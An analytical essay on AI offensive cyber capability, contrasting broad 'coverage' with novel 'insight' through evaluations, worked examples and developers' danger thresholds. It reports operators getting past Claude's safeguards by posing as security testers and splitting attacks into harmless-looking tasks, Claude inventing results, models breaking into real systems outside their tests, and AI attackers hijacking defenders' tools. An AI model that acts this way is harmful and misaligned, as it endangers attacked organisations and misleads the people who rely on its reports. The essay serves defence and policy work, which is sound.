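All three models ran with their safeguards against misuse switched off, so the results describe the models' abilities rather than what a member of the public could make them do. AISI considers the results "a floor, not a ceiling", because a better harness, a larger budget or a human partner might improve them.

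### When someone is defending

Zero Energy had automatic protection on its machines, but no person or AI system watched for an intruder and responded. This favours persistence, since a day-long attack would otherwise give the defenders a day to notice it. The test can't show whether the Astra models would have done the same research quietly, or whether they could have stayed in the network once somebody was looking for them.

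Irregular's results give some reason for doubt, because the newer model, GPT-6 Astra, improved on Sol much more at breaking in than at avoiding detection. On the group of smaller tasks that test evasion, Astra succeeded on 52 percent of its attempts and Sol on 51 percent, though Astra did better than Sol in the two other groups. On Irregular's ten longer attack scenarios, Astra's average success rate was 59 percent, compared with 27 percent for Sol, and Astra completed nine of the ten at least once.

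RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* recommends that tests include active defenders because models may soon solve all the ranges without them. RAND also saw one AI model use progress that another had made on the same system, which saved it time and money. Testers who forget to reset a target between runs could therefore credit the second model with the first one's work.

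A few researchers have started to test AI attackers against AI defenders. In one set of 20 experiments, the attackers took over between 2 and 12 machines in each of ten attacks on a simulated business network. The defenders won or forced a stalemate in all ten attacks on a simulated military network. Changing the attackers' style or the defenders' model didn't change this pattern, so the design of the network seems to have mattered most.

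In eight of the ten business attacks, the attackers took over the defenders' own software for managing machines and used it to send commands. The researchers had not suggested this, and it wasn't in the descriptions of real hacking groups that the attackers were imitating. But using a defender's tools against them is an old trick, and the attackers used it often, so the model probably already knew the general idea and recognised a good place to use it.

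## What does each source of success mean for attackers and defenders?

A threat model describes who might attack a system, what they want and how they could get in. Coverage and insight need different threat models because they put different organisations at risk.

An attacker who relies on coverage looks for anyone who has left a known weakness open. This suits a criminal who wants ransoms or passwords to sell and doesn't mind who the victims are. Such an attacker wastes only a few attempts on a secure company. Speed matters too, because attackers can study a new patch and exploit the flaw it fixes before slower organisations install it. In its 2025 forecast, the NCSC expected some systems to keep pace with AI-enabled threats and a large proportion to fall behind.

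An attacker with insight can break into an organisation that has installed every patch. This ability is useful to a spy who wants one particular company's research. A new attack idea can do the most damage when it works on a shared component, such as a login system that thousands of companies use.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. There are 100,000 ordinary organisations and 200 hardened ones. One percent of the ordinary organisations have a known, unpatched flaw, and none of the hardened ones do. In both groups, 20 percent use a product with an undiscovered flaw. An attack on a vulnerable organisation works half the time.

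| | Ordinary organisations | Hardened organisations |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker uses known flaws | 1,000 vulnerable, 500 victims | none vulnerable, no victims |
| Attacker uses the new flaw | 20,000 vulnerable, 10,000 victims | 40 vulnerable, 20 victims |

The estimate of 20 hardened victims is probably too high, since mitigations should make the attack fail more often. If the attack worked one time in ten, there would be four victims.

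To get the 10,000 ordinary victims, the attacker needs the insight and also has to reach all 20,000 vulnerable organisations before a patch comes out. An attacker with the same insight who could attack only 100 of them would get 50 victims.

Once the product's maintainers publish a patch, the new flaw becomes a known one. Suppose half of the remaining users install the patch every two weeks, while attackers study it to build an exploit and then attack everyone at once. If building the exploit takes 28 days, 5,000 ordinary organisations are still vulnerable and 2,500 become victims. If an AI system builds it in one day, about 19,000 are still vulnerable and 9,500 become victims. The number of victims almost quadruples without anyone having a new idea. To bring it back down to 2,500, organisations would have to patch 28 times faster, with half of the remaining users patching every 12 hours.

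### When search finds the new flaw

The two threat models merge if the undiscovered flaw is a textbook mistake in code that nobody had checked. An attacker could then find it by searching, without any insight, and use it against hardened organisations. The victims would be no better off than if finding the flaw had taken insight, since they would have no patch in either case.

The difference is how much the attacker has to spend. Suppose each run of an AI system costs $30, as in Heelan's experiment, and has a one in 10,000 chance of finding a usable flaw. Finding one would cost $300,000 on average. That is $30 for each of the 10,000 ordinary victims, which a criminal might easily earn back, but $15,000 for each of the 20 hardened victims, which is too much for most criminals but cheap for a government. A better model that succeeded on one run in 100 would reduce the total to $3,000, which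 almost anyone could afford.

The Astra models' success on AISI's Zero Energy network suggests that AI systems can already find new ways into some hardened networks. However, Zorz notes that AISI didn't measure how much the models would help a human attacker.

Insight also increases coverage, because once someone has a new idea, others can reuse it. Return-oriented programming was new in 2007, but it is now a standard technique that a cheap model can learn from public text. If a very strong model invents an attack and the method becomes public, much weaker systems can start trying it on thousands of targets.

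### What attackers have done so far

The attacks that the NCSC describes in *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (24 November 2026) fit the coverage model closely, since they were cheap and persistent but exploited no new weaknesses. In *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks*, Faisal (2026) adds that the tools tried an organisation's internet-facing services "in quick succession". Some attacks caused downtime, and others gave the attackers a foothold in the network.

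State-backed hackers have been using the same kind of tool as criminals. According to Martin, the tool getting the most attention was Artex, reportedly behind a break-in at the European Commission in October. The FBI warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups were using it. Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, said the threat was growing "not because AI has invented new ways to attack us". In his view, AI was finding weaknesses that organisations had previously got away with.

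#### The 2025 espionage campaign

An earlier case fits the two models less well. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation the company detected in September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group chose about 30 targets, including major technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Its operators told Claude they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences. They also split the attacks into small tasks that each looked harmless alone.

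Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the hands-on work. It mapped networks, looked for flaws, tried stolen passwords and sorted through stolen data. In one typical sequence, Claude worked for one to four hours and the human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack. An operator who spends ten minutes on a four-hour attack could in principle supervise 24 such attacks at once.

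Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. The attackers relied mostly on open-source tools for testing security, and the software they wrote themselves mainly connected those tools to Claude. Claude often exaggerated its results and sometimes invented them, for example by reporting passwords that didn't work, so the attackers had to check everything.

The methods were familiar, but the victims were the sort of organisation the insight model is about. One explanation is that valuable targets aren't always hardened. Suppose a large company has 500 services facing the internet, and each has a 0.5 percent chance of containing a known weakness. If those chances are independent, there is a 92 percent chance that at least one service is weak. A human attacker might get bored before finding it, but Claude catalogued hundreds of services without guidance. Perhaps few large organisations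 are as free of known flaws as the 200 in the worked example.

#### Later cases

Anthropic's later investigations also found little sign that new techniques made attackers dangerous. Anthropic studied 832 accounts it had banned for hacking-related misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. It concluded that orchestration, meaning how well users organised the AI's work, now separated high-risk users from low-risk ones, and that technical skill no longer did.

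Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. According to CyberScoop, the report concludes that AI has removed the skill advantage that state-sponsored hackers had over lone criminals. One case was an "exploit foundry" run by Chinese undergraduates. It seems to show craft becoming widely available, since students can use AI to build exploits for known flaws without inventing anything.

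Anthropic can see only what people do with its own models, and it doesn't publish a random sample. WDBO quotes the company as saying the cases it publishes are the most notable and novel it has found and "aren't typical misuse". Typical misuse is therefore probably less inventive.

### Would anyone notice a new technique?

Agencies and companies can report only the attacks that somebody detects. Security software often looks for signs of known methods, so it may miss new ones. Suppose attackers carry out 1,000 attacks and use a new method in ten of them. If defenders notice 90 percent of the ordinary attacks but only 10 percent of the new ones, they will record 891 ordinary attacks and one new one. New methods would account for 1 percent of the attacks but only about 0.1 percent of the records.

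Attackers also have a reason to use a new technique sparingly, because every use gives someone a chance to discover it and fix the flaw it exploits. The attacker in the worked example might prefer spying on 20 hardened organisations for a year to robbing 10,000 ordinary ones in a week. The lack of new techniques in the NCSC's account is therefore good evidence about mass attacks, which are hard to hide, but weaker evidence about espionage.

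This problem affects tests less because testers can keep a full record of what a model does. During security evaluations in the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta got into real systems outside the tests. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that most of them got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed passwords or keys. So even leading models often succeeded without a new idea, but these cases don't show what the models would have done if the basic methods had failed.

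### How open models spread coverage

A company that runs its own model can watch for attacks and ban the attackers, as Anthropic did in 2025. People who download a model can run it on their own computers, where its developer can't monitor them, and can try to remove its safeguards.

Governments have started testing such models for hacking ability. In July 2026, AISI and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published an assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese open model. They used ExploitBench (NIST, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026), which is a sensible test for a cheap model that anyone can use, because an attacker who can turn known flaws into exploits can attack everyone who hasn't installed the patch. The test is much weaker evidence of whether the model could find a new way into a hardened target.

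Such exploits are already cheap to build. If an exploit cost $1,000, like GLM 5.3's attacks on Firefox, and hit the 9,500 victims in the worked example, building it would cost about 11 cents per victim, not counting the cost of carrying out the attacks.

Open models may not lag far behind on harder attacks either. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports an estimate, based on AISI's work, that open models trail the best models by four to six months. The NCSC therefore expects open models to gain abilities like those of the Astra models during 2027. If so, defenders have a few months to fix the flaws that the strongest models can find before cheap models can find them too.

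### What basic security stops

According to Martin, the NCSC said that good security practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen. In the worked example, if more reliable patching cut the share of organisations with a known flaw from 1 percent to 0.1 percent, known flaws would produce 50 victims instead of 500, but the new flaw would still produce 10,000.

Some basic measures do help against flaws that nobody knows about. If a quarter of the product's users disconnected it from the internet, attackers using the new flaw would have 7,500 ordinary victims instead of 10,000. Dividing a network into separate parts limits what an intruder can reach from the first machine. Monitoring can catch an intruder who got in by an unknown route if they then do something suspicious, such as copying thousands of files. New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre tells organisations to assume that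 attackers will get in, and to combine several layers of defence with monitoring and a response plan.

#### The advice of 1 December

When AISI published the Zero Energy results, the British agency responded with NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). KBY Technologies reports that it gave organisations three priorities:

1. Disconnect systems that don't need to be on the internet. Patch the rest "within hours (rather than days)" and monitor them continuously.
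2. Replace or remove old internet-facing systems that nobody can scan, patch or monitor. Until then, assume that attackers may already have broken into them.
3. Strengthen everything else, for example by using passkeys (which replace passwords), testing backups and practising the response to an attack.

If the company with 500 internet-facing services followed the first priority and cut them to 50, its chance of having at least one with a known weakness would fall from 92 percent to 22 percent. Attackers would also have fewer places to try a new technique.

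The NCSC said any analysis of cyber risk from 2025 or earlier was probably out of date. It said it was "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could break into some UK company networks, especially those that don't meet its security standards. But it warned against treating AISI's results as proof that AI could reliably break into any hardened organisation, and it expected such attacks to be detectable.

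The agency's advice had changed little since the week before, because many of the same measures help against both familiar and new attacks. It had mainly become more urgent, since an organisation that used to have days to install a patch may now have hours.

### Do defenders gain more from searching?

Defenders can also use coverage. A software company can search its code before releasing it, without building any exploits, and one fix then protects every customer. *A new frontier in artificial intelligence*, from New Zealand's NCSC, says that AI's skill at finding flaws is useful to developers as well as attackers, and that Claude Mythos Preview has already found thousands of serious flaws.

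The benefit of searching first depends on how hard the flaws are to find. Suppose a program has 100 flaws. Its maker runs an AI system on it 100 times and fixes every flaw the system finds. An attacker then runs the same system 100 times.

| Chance of finding each flaw per run | Maker finds | Left in the program | Attacker then finds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 99.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 0.1% | 9.5 | 90.5 | 8.6 |

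These are averages, and they assume the runs are independent. The maker leaves almost nothing for the attacker if the flaws are easy to find, but if they are hard to find, the attacker finds eight or nine that the maker missed, even though the maker searched first and made as many runs. One flaw may be enough for an attack, and to leave the attacker with fewer than one on average, the maker would need about 2,250 runs, more than 22 times as many as the attacker.

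A large company might well pay for that, but many widely used programs depend on volunteers. Searching first also doesn't help if finding a flaw takes an idea that the maker's AI system never has. A commentary published by RUSI, a British defence think tank, argues that if both sides can find flaws with similar tools, the advantage will shift to whatever people can still do better than AI. Its examples are niche skills, operations that involve physical equipment, and threats from insiders.

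#### Why attackers can automate more

David Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, argued in September 2026 that AI would help attackers more than defenders, at least for now. Attackers get a clear signal when an exploit works, but defenders often can't tell whether they have succeeded, because a quiet network might be secure or contain an undetected intruder.

Mistakes also do more harm when defenders make them. A failed attack usually does the attacker little harm, but a defender works on systems that people are using, so a bad patch could cut off every employee who works remotely. According to Martin, Chismon therefore concluded that a person has to weigh each defensive action and take responsibility for it.

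The argument is strong for running a network but weaker for searching code. Companies can test a copy of their software as aggressively as they like, and a crash is as clear a signal to them as to an attacker. Defenders can therefore automate finding flaws more easily than fixing them.

The NCSC is nevertheless building an automated defence system called Cyber Shield, which is meant to use AI agents to find and fix weaknesses in government networks and critical infrastructure. AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*, about joint work with the NCSC, is also more hopeful than Chismon. It argues that defenders can use AI to strengthen systems, investigate threats and speed up their response, and that preparing now could help them keep an advantage.

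### The limits of patching

Finding more flaws helps only if organisations install the patches. NCSC's *Preparing for a ‘vulnerability patch wave’* (2026) told them to get ready for a rush of updates as AI uncovered decades of mistakes and shortcuts. The Record reports that NCSC chief technology officer Ollie Whitehouse warned in the post that updates would be needed across all of an organisation's technology.

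Suppose an IT department can test and install 50 patches a week. It can cope with 40 new ones a week, but if the number doubles to 80, its backlog grows by 30 a week. After ten weeks it has 300 patches waiting, and attackers can learn from each one about a flaw that is still open. However, the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, warned in a letter quoted by Whitehouse (2026), in *CTO at NCSC Summary*, that faster patching could itself cause problems if firms can't adapt their testing and recovery safely.

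By September 2026, software makers had been issuing patches at record rates for months, but Martin reported no comparable rise in attacks. The NCSC later reported that a marked rise in attacks began that month. Attackers may have been using the new patches to find unpatched systems, but the timing is weak evidence for this. The NCSC attributed the rise largely to the spread of attack tools and cheap models, and patches don't fix some of the weaknesses it described, such as forgotten keys.

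Organisations that can't install every patch can start with the flaws that attackers are known to use. This works best when attackers use only a few, as they have so far. Whitehouse cites research that found confirmed attacks on 3,769 of 253,912 catalogued flaws, or about 1.5 percent. The true share may be higher, since nobody detects every attack. Attackers may have used so few partly because exploits took a lot of skilled work. If so, cheap AI could make many of the other 250,000 flaws worth attacking, and defenders would find it much harder to tell which patches could wait.

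## Do danger thresholds distinguish the two?

AI developers have to choose safeguards for a model before anyone knows how people will misuse it. Most base the choice on capability thresholds, which describe abilities that would make severe harm more likely if a model had them. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic published the first framework of this kind in September 2023, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones.

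Capability thresholds are the most common kind because capabilities indicate risk better than computing power does and are easier to measure than risk itself. The Frontier Model Forum notes that a developer could instead base a threshold on the computing power used in training, an estimated level of risk, or a particular harmful outcome.

### What crossing a threshold requires

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels, High and Critical. A High model makes existing routes to severe harm significantly more dangerous, and a Critical model opens a new one "with no ready precedent". OpenAI defines severe harm as death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

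Before releasing a High model, OpenAI must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and it must protect the model from theft while developing it. A Critical model needs safeguards during development too, even if OpenAI never plans to release it. OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified those safeguards. A group of OpenAI leaders recommends what to do, the company's leadership decides, and a committee of the board oversees the decision.

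GPT-6 Astra was the first model to test the Critical rule. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, announced stricter security for Astra and a pause on only the internal work with it that didn't yet comply. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the largest planned training run was still on hold on 18 August while smaller ones continued. Monitoring added roughly 20 percent to the computing cost of the work it covered. OpenAI confirmed the Critical classification on 1 September and released Astra two days later, initially limiting advanced hacking work to a small group of testers.

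### OpenAI's cyber levels, clause by clause

The wording that OpenAI applied to Astra dates from April 2025. A model reaches High if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". OpenAI's two examples are automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets" and automating the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that are useful in real attacks.

The High threshold is therefore mainly about coverage. OpenAI says it is concerned that models at this level will automate existing kinds of attack and increase their volume. Craft matters too, because a shortage of skilled people is one limit on how many attacks a group can carry out.

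OpenAI's early warnings about the High threshold fit this reading. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reports that OpenAI pointed to models' growing ability to work longer on their own, which made brute-force attacks more feasible. Such attacks try possibilities until one works, so they depend on persistence. OpenAI released the first model it treated as High for hacking in February 2026.

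A model reaches Critical if it can find zero-days and build working exploits for them in many hardened, critical systems without human help. It also reaches Critical if it can devise and carry out new strategies for complete attacks on hardened targets when given only a general goal. The table shows what the main phrases measure. Autonomy here means working without a person's help.

| Level | Wording | What it mostly measures |
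|---|---|---|
| High | "scaling cyber operations" | Coverage |
| High | "automating end-to-end" | Autonomy and craft |
| High | "reasonably hardened targets" | Craft |
| Critical, first way | "functional zero-day exploits" | Craft, with coverage or insight |
| Critical, first way | "many" systems | Coverage |
| Critical, first way | "hardened" systems | Craft or insight |
| Critical, first way | "without human intervention" | Autonomy |
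| Critical, second way | "devise" and "novel strategies" | Insight |
| Critical, second way | "execute end-to-end" | Craft and persistence |
| Critical, second way | "only a high level desired goal" | Autonomy |

The zero-day condition doesn't require a new idea. A model could meet it by reading all the code of 50 well-defended systems, finding one overlooked textbook mistake in each, and building a working exploit for every one.

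Only the strategy condition seems to require insight, and even that depends on what "novel" means. In explaining the risk, OpenAI gives "novel zero-days" as an example of what makes an operation novel. If any newly found flaw counts, an attack using a textbook mistake would be novel if nobody had found that particular mistake before. OpenAI's other example, a new method of controlling the machines an attacker has taken over, is closer to a new technique.

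OpenAI considers novel operations the most serious threat because they are "unpredictable and scarce". If a model could produce many of them, they would be almost as dangerous despite being less scarce.

### The evidence on GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* explains that Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, could find vulnerabilities and build parts of exploits but could not carry out complete attacks on hardened targets by itself, which kept it below the Critical threshold.

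OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives three kinds of evidence that Astra crossed the threshold: benchmarks, tests supervised by OpenAI's experts, and Irregular's evaluation. Much of the benchmark evidence can't meet either condition by itself. ExploitBench, where Astra scored 100 percent, uses known flaws, and OpenAI suspects that recall of those flaws inflated the score. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw, then exploited a different published flaw from memory.

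A new internal test, Sandbox Bench, is more relevant because all but one of its flaws are zero-days. It has 22 challenges based on the kinds of software OpenAI uses internally, such as programs that read files or control access to the internet. Astra solved ten and Sol solved one. The results show that Astra can exploit unknown flaws, but they are weaker evidence that it can do so in hardened critical systems, because OpenAI relies on other layers of defence as well as this software.

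#### The expert-led assessments

The tests on a real browser and operating system most closely match the wording of the zero-day condition. OpenAI gave Astra the source code, standard research tools, web access and a goal, and let it run up to 64 subagents, which are copies of the model working on parts of the problem. The experts supervised for safety and checked the results, but they were not allowed to suggest ideas or steer the research.

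Astra took 29 hours to find several unknown flaws in the browser and combine them into an exploit that escaped the sandbox. The experts then discovered that this copy of the browser lacked some of the mitigations in the public version. They asked Astra to adapt the exploit to the public version, which took another 12 hours. In the operating-system test, Astra started with an ordinary user's access and gained full control within 12 hours.

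OpenAI announced on 1 September that Astra had combined several vulnerabilities in the operating-system exploit. But according to the system card, published two days later, Astra found several and used only one in the finished exploit. The difference matters because an exploit that uses one flaw gives less reason to think Astra combined techniques in a new way than an exploit that chains several.

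The tests also gave Astra a lot of room to try many approaches. If all 64 subagents had worked throughout the 41-hour browser test, they would have done 2,624 hours of work. That is an upper limit, because OpenAI doesn't report how many subagents Astra used. It also doesn't report how many approaches failed. Web access would also have let Astra look up documented techniques.

#### Which condition does this support?

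The expert-led tests are good evidence that Astra meets most of the zero-day condition. It found unknown flaws and built working exploits in software that OpenAI's experts considered hardened. Asking it to adapt the browser exploit was a small human intervention, but the request corrected a problem with the target and didn't supply a technical idea.

The evidence is weakest for the word "many". OpenAI ran several such tests but describes results for only two products. Irregular's FrontierCyber challenges covered far more products, but it saw no success against fully hardened targets. So the best evidence for "many" and the best evidence for "hardened" come from different tests. OpenAI may have further evidence that it hasn't published.

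Less public evidence supports the strategy condition. Astra worked from a general goal, but OpenAI withheld the details of the exploits to protect people who haven't installed patches, so outsiders can't tell whether Astra did anything new apart from finding the flaws. AISI's later tests on the Zero Energy network are better evidence, because both Astra models planned and carried out attacks across a whole network. AISI published those tests three months after OpenAI had made its decision.

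OpenAI doesn't specify which condition Astra met. Its 1 September summary follows the zero-day condition, describing a model that can find unknown flaws and "develop ways to exploit them" in many well-protected systems. The system card changes this to "develop new ways to exploit them". OpenAI doesn't explain why it added "new", and an exploit for a newly found flaw can itself be new without using a new technique.

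### What "hardened" means

Irregular's finding seems to contradict OpenAI's. If "hardened" has the same meaning in both, Astra either can or can't defeat hardened targets.

One likely explanation is that OpenAI and Irregular used different standards. OpenAI's High threshold refers to "reasonably hardened" targets and its Critical threshold to "hardened" ones. Irregular's report on Astra adds a third grade, "fully hardened", without defining it. A browser with its normal settings has many mitigations, but a high-security organisation might also restrict which websites it can open and run it on a separate machine. Astra's exploit for the official browser might then count as a success against a hardened target but not a fully hardened one.

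The testing conditions also differed. Irregular's tests ran without access to the public internet, and some of its targets were phones and routers. An attack on a phone can require getting through more layers than an attack on a single program. Astra might also have done better on some of Irregular's challenges with 64 subagents and 41 hours. If so, the two results differ partly because of coverage.

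Astra's failures on Irregular's Elite challenges are also weak evidence of a limit, since there were only seven such challenges, according to the OpenAI system card.

A threshold that depends on the word "hardened" therefore needs a list of the defences that must be switched on. Similarly, the Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that the industry has limited agreement on what counts as a security "best practice".

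### Other developers' thresholds

The Forum's comparison of its members' thresholds shows that few of them separate coverage from insight.

| Developer | What the threshold describes | What it mostly measures |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Helping a moderately skilled person find valuable new vulnerabilities and automate exploiting them | Craft and coverage |
| Anthropic | Significantly improving or automating sophisticated, destructive attacks | Any of them |
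| Google | Giving enough help with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale | Total harm |
| Meta, Cyber 1 | Automatically breaking into a company network that follows best practice | Craft and autonomy |
| Meta, Cyber 2 | Automatically exploiting critical zero-days in popular software before defenders can find and patch them | Craft and speed |
| Meta, Cyber 3 | Causing widespread economic damage through large-scale fraud and scams | Coverage |
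| Microsoft, Critical | Helping a low-skilled person exploit major vulnerabilities, or helping experts develop new strategies against hardened targets | Craft in the first case, insight in the second |

Anthropic's examples include finding new chains of zero-days, writing complex malicious software, and running large intrusions that are hard to detect. Finding the chains may involve insight, while running the intrusions depends more on craft and coverage, but any of the three could be enough to meet the threshold. The Forum's wording may be out of date, because Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026 around published safety goals and reports that estimate the risk from all its deployed models. Version 3.4 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect in July.

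Google's threshold depends on expected harm, so the source of the harm makes no difference. Ten thousand attacks that each cost $100,000 do $1 billion of damage, which is also the expected cost of one attack with a 10 percent chance of costing $10 billion. A model could reach the threshold by making either possible.

Microsoft comes closest to separating persistence from ingenuity, although it puts both at the same level. Its wording also allows for the possibility that new ideas are most useful to experts. The Forum notes that frameworks generally give little attention to highly skilled, well-funded attackers, who may be able to do the most harm.

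The Forum finds that most frameworks have two main thresholds. One is for helping non-experts carry out sophisticated attacks, which is mainly a matter of skill, and the other is for carrying out attacks without human help, which is mainly a matter of autonomy. Nearly every company also treats zero-day discovery as a major step. The Forum describes this as a move to finding "entirely new attack vectors", though many zero-days are familiar kinds of mistakes.

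The Forum leaves open how to compare a small amount of help to many beginners, which could add up to a lot of harm, with help that lets a single attacker do something on a large scale. This question is closer to the difference between coverage and insight.

#### The EU's Code of Practice

Under the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, developers should explain how they assess and reduce serious risks. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is its public summary of how it does this, and also serves to meet California's frontier AI law. The framework's definition of cyber offence covers large-scale, sophisticated attacks, and lists both automated vulnerability discovery and "attack scaling" as ways a model could contribute.

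OpenAI then sets three tiers. Tier 1 covers help with known methods of attack. Tiers 2 and 3 largely repeat the wording of High and Critical, but someone who read only the examples might think that Tier 2 required more originality than Tier 3. In the examples, a Tier 2 model can increase the volume of existing attacks and also show "technical novelty" in finding and exploiting flaws. The Tier 3 examples describe autonomy, resilience and unknown vulnerabilities, but don't mention new techniques.

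### A clearer division in biology

OpenAI's biological thresholds separate known threats from new ones more clearly. A model reaches High if it meaningfully helps a beginner create a known biological or chemical threat, and Critical if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one.

The division isn't perfect, because a model can also reach Critical by completing the whole process of making a known threat without human help. So autonomy can be enough without any new idea, much as it can in hacking. But the biological wording at least distinguishes helping a beginner with something known from helping an expert with something new.

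OpenAI also tests the two abilities separately. For the High threshold, it mainly tests whether a model can solve practical laboratory problems as well as experts. For the Critical threshold, it considers creative ideas and new designs important bottlenecks, and uses harmless research problems as stand-ins for harmful ones. In one test, the model predicts how small changes to a well-studied human protein affect its function. The answers come from unpublished experiments, so the model can't have memorised them.

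Astra scored 0.40 on that test, below the provisional threshold of 0.60, and was also below the thresholds on the other three tests. OpenAI therefore classified it as High in biology, although it had classified the same model as Critical in hacking. OpenAI admits that these thresholds are difficult to set, and it based them partly on a survey of 14 outside experts.

The system card has no equivalent test for hacking. Its hacking tests measure whether Astra can find flaws, exploit them and complete attacks, but not whether it can invent a technique. An equivalent test could check whether a model arrives by itself at methods that security researchers have discovered but not published.

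The division is harder to make in hacking than in biology. Governments keep lists of dangerous biological agents, so an evaluator can compare a new agent with known ones. In hacking, security researchers find new flaws every day, mostly of familiar types, and many techniques are never published. The number of attacks also matters more in hacking, where thousands of minor break-ins can add up to serious harm.

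### Should developers split the cyber thresholds?

The main argument for separate thresholds is that coverage and insight need different safeguards. Suppose a developer lets each user test no more than 100 organisations a day. This limit would do a lot to contain an attacker who relies on known flaws, who would need 1,000 days to try all 100,000 ordinary organisations in the invented example. It would do very little to contain an attacker with a new technique, who could try all 200 hardened organisations in two days.

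Restricting who can use a model makes more sense if the model is capable of insight. The developer could reserve such a model for people whose identity and purpose it has checked, and have the model report new techniques to the affected software makers before anyone else learns of them. Applying the same restriction to a model that was merely good at searching would keep many defenders from checking their own code. A limit on how many organisations' software each user could test would hardly affect these defenders, because a software maker might need thousands of runs but would make them all on its own program.

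Security specialists already find the distinction useful. Irregular's *Offensive Cyber Capabilities Analysis* describes especially valuable abilities that it calls "cyber-strengths". Most let an attacker carry out many more attacks, succeed against hardened targets, or both. A developer could use similar categories to tell defenders what to prepare for, such as many familiar attacks or a few that their security software won't recognise.

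The main argument against a split is that harm is what matters. A hospital that loses its computers suffers just as much if the attacker used an old technique. The Forum cites NotPetya as an example of a catastrophic cyberattack, and it spread partly through a Windows flaw that Microsoft had patched three months earlier. OpenAI's worst-case scenarios for Astra include an exploit that spreads by itself through a widely used system, and a textbook mistake could make such an exploit possible. A developer that treated coverage as the lesser danger might protect a model too lightly.

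A second objection is that people may recognize insight only in hindsight. A developer has to decide about safeguards before release, or earlier for a Critical model. But Anthropic's researchers took nearly a month to become confident in Mythos's attack on AES, and even experts can't be sure that a technique is new. Failed tests don't rule out insight either, because a model may have useful new ideas too rarely for one to appear in a test.

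OpenAI sometimes treats a model as having crossed a threshold because it can't rule out that the model has, as it did with Astra in August. This precautionary rule is hard to apply to insight, because a developer may never be able to rule it out in a strong model. The developer would then have to either apply the strictest safeguards to every strong model or wait for proof of insight, which might come from an attack.

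More thresholds would also give developers more vague words to interpret. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, called the standard for High safeguards "super vague" and found it unclear how much assurance was enough. Splitting a level in two wouldn't make the standard clearer, and a company might be tempted to put a model in the half with lighter requirements.

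Developers can match access to capability without splitting their thresholds. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) describes two tiers in Daybreak, OpenAI's program for defenders. Daybreak Blue offers GPT-5.6 Sol without some of its usual restrictions on hacking, while Daybreak Red offers a specialised model for testing exploits and more advanced research. Shao (2026) reports in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* that OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber in November to only a small number of approved customers. These tiers depend on the user and the type of work, but a developer could use the same approach to limit access to a model's most inventive abilities to a smaller group.

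The objections are stronger against separate triggers than against separate reporting. A developer could keep one threshold based on possible harm and act as soon as it couldn't rule out that a model had crossed it. It could then work out how much of the danger came from coverage and how much from insight, adjusting the safeguards as this became clearer. The developer wouldn't have to wait for proof of originality before acting, and it would still learn whether limiting volume was likely to help.

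Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI is rewriting its Preparedness Framework, which gives the company an opportunity to do this. The new version could require the company to state which condition a Critical model had met and which defences were on in each test. For expert-led tests, it could also require the company to report the number of failed attempts and have outside specialists judge, in private if necessary, whether they had seen the technique before.
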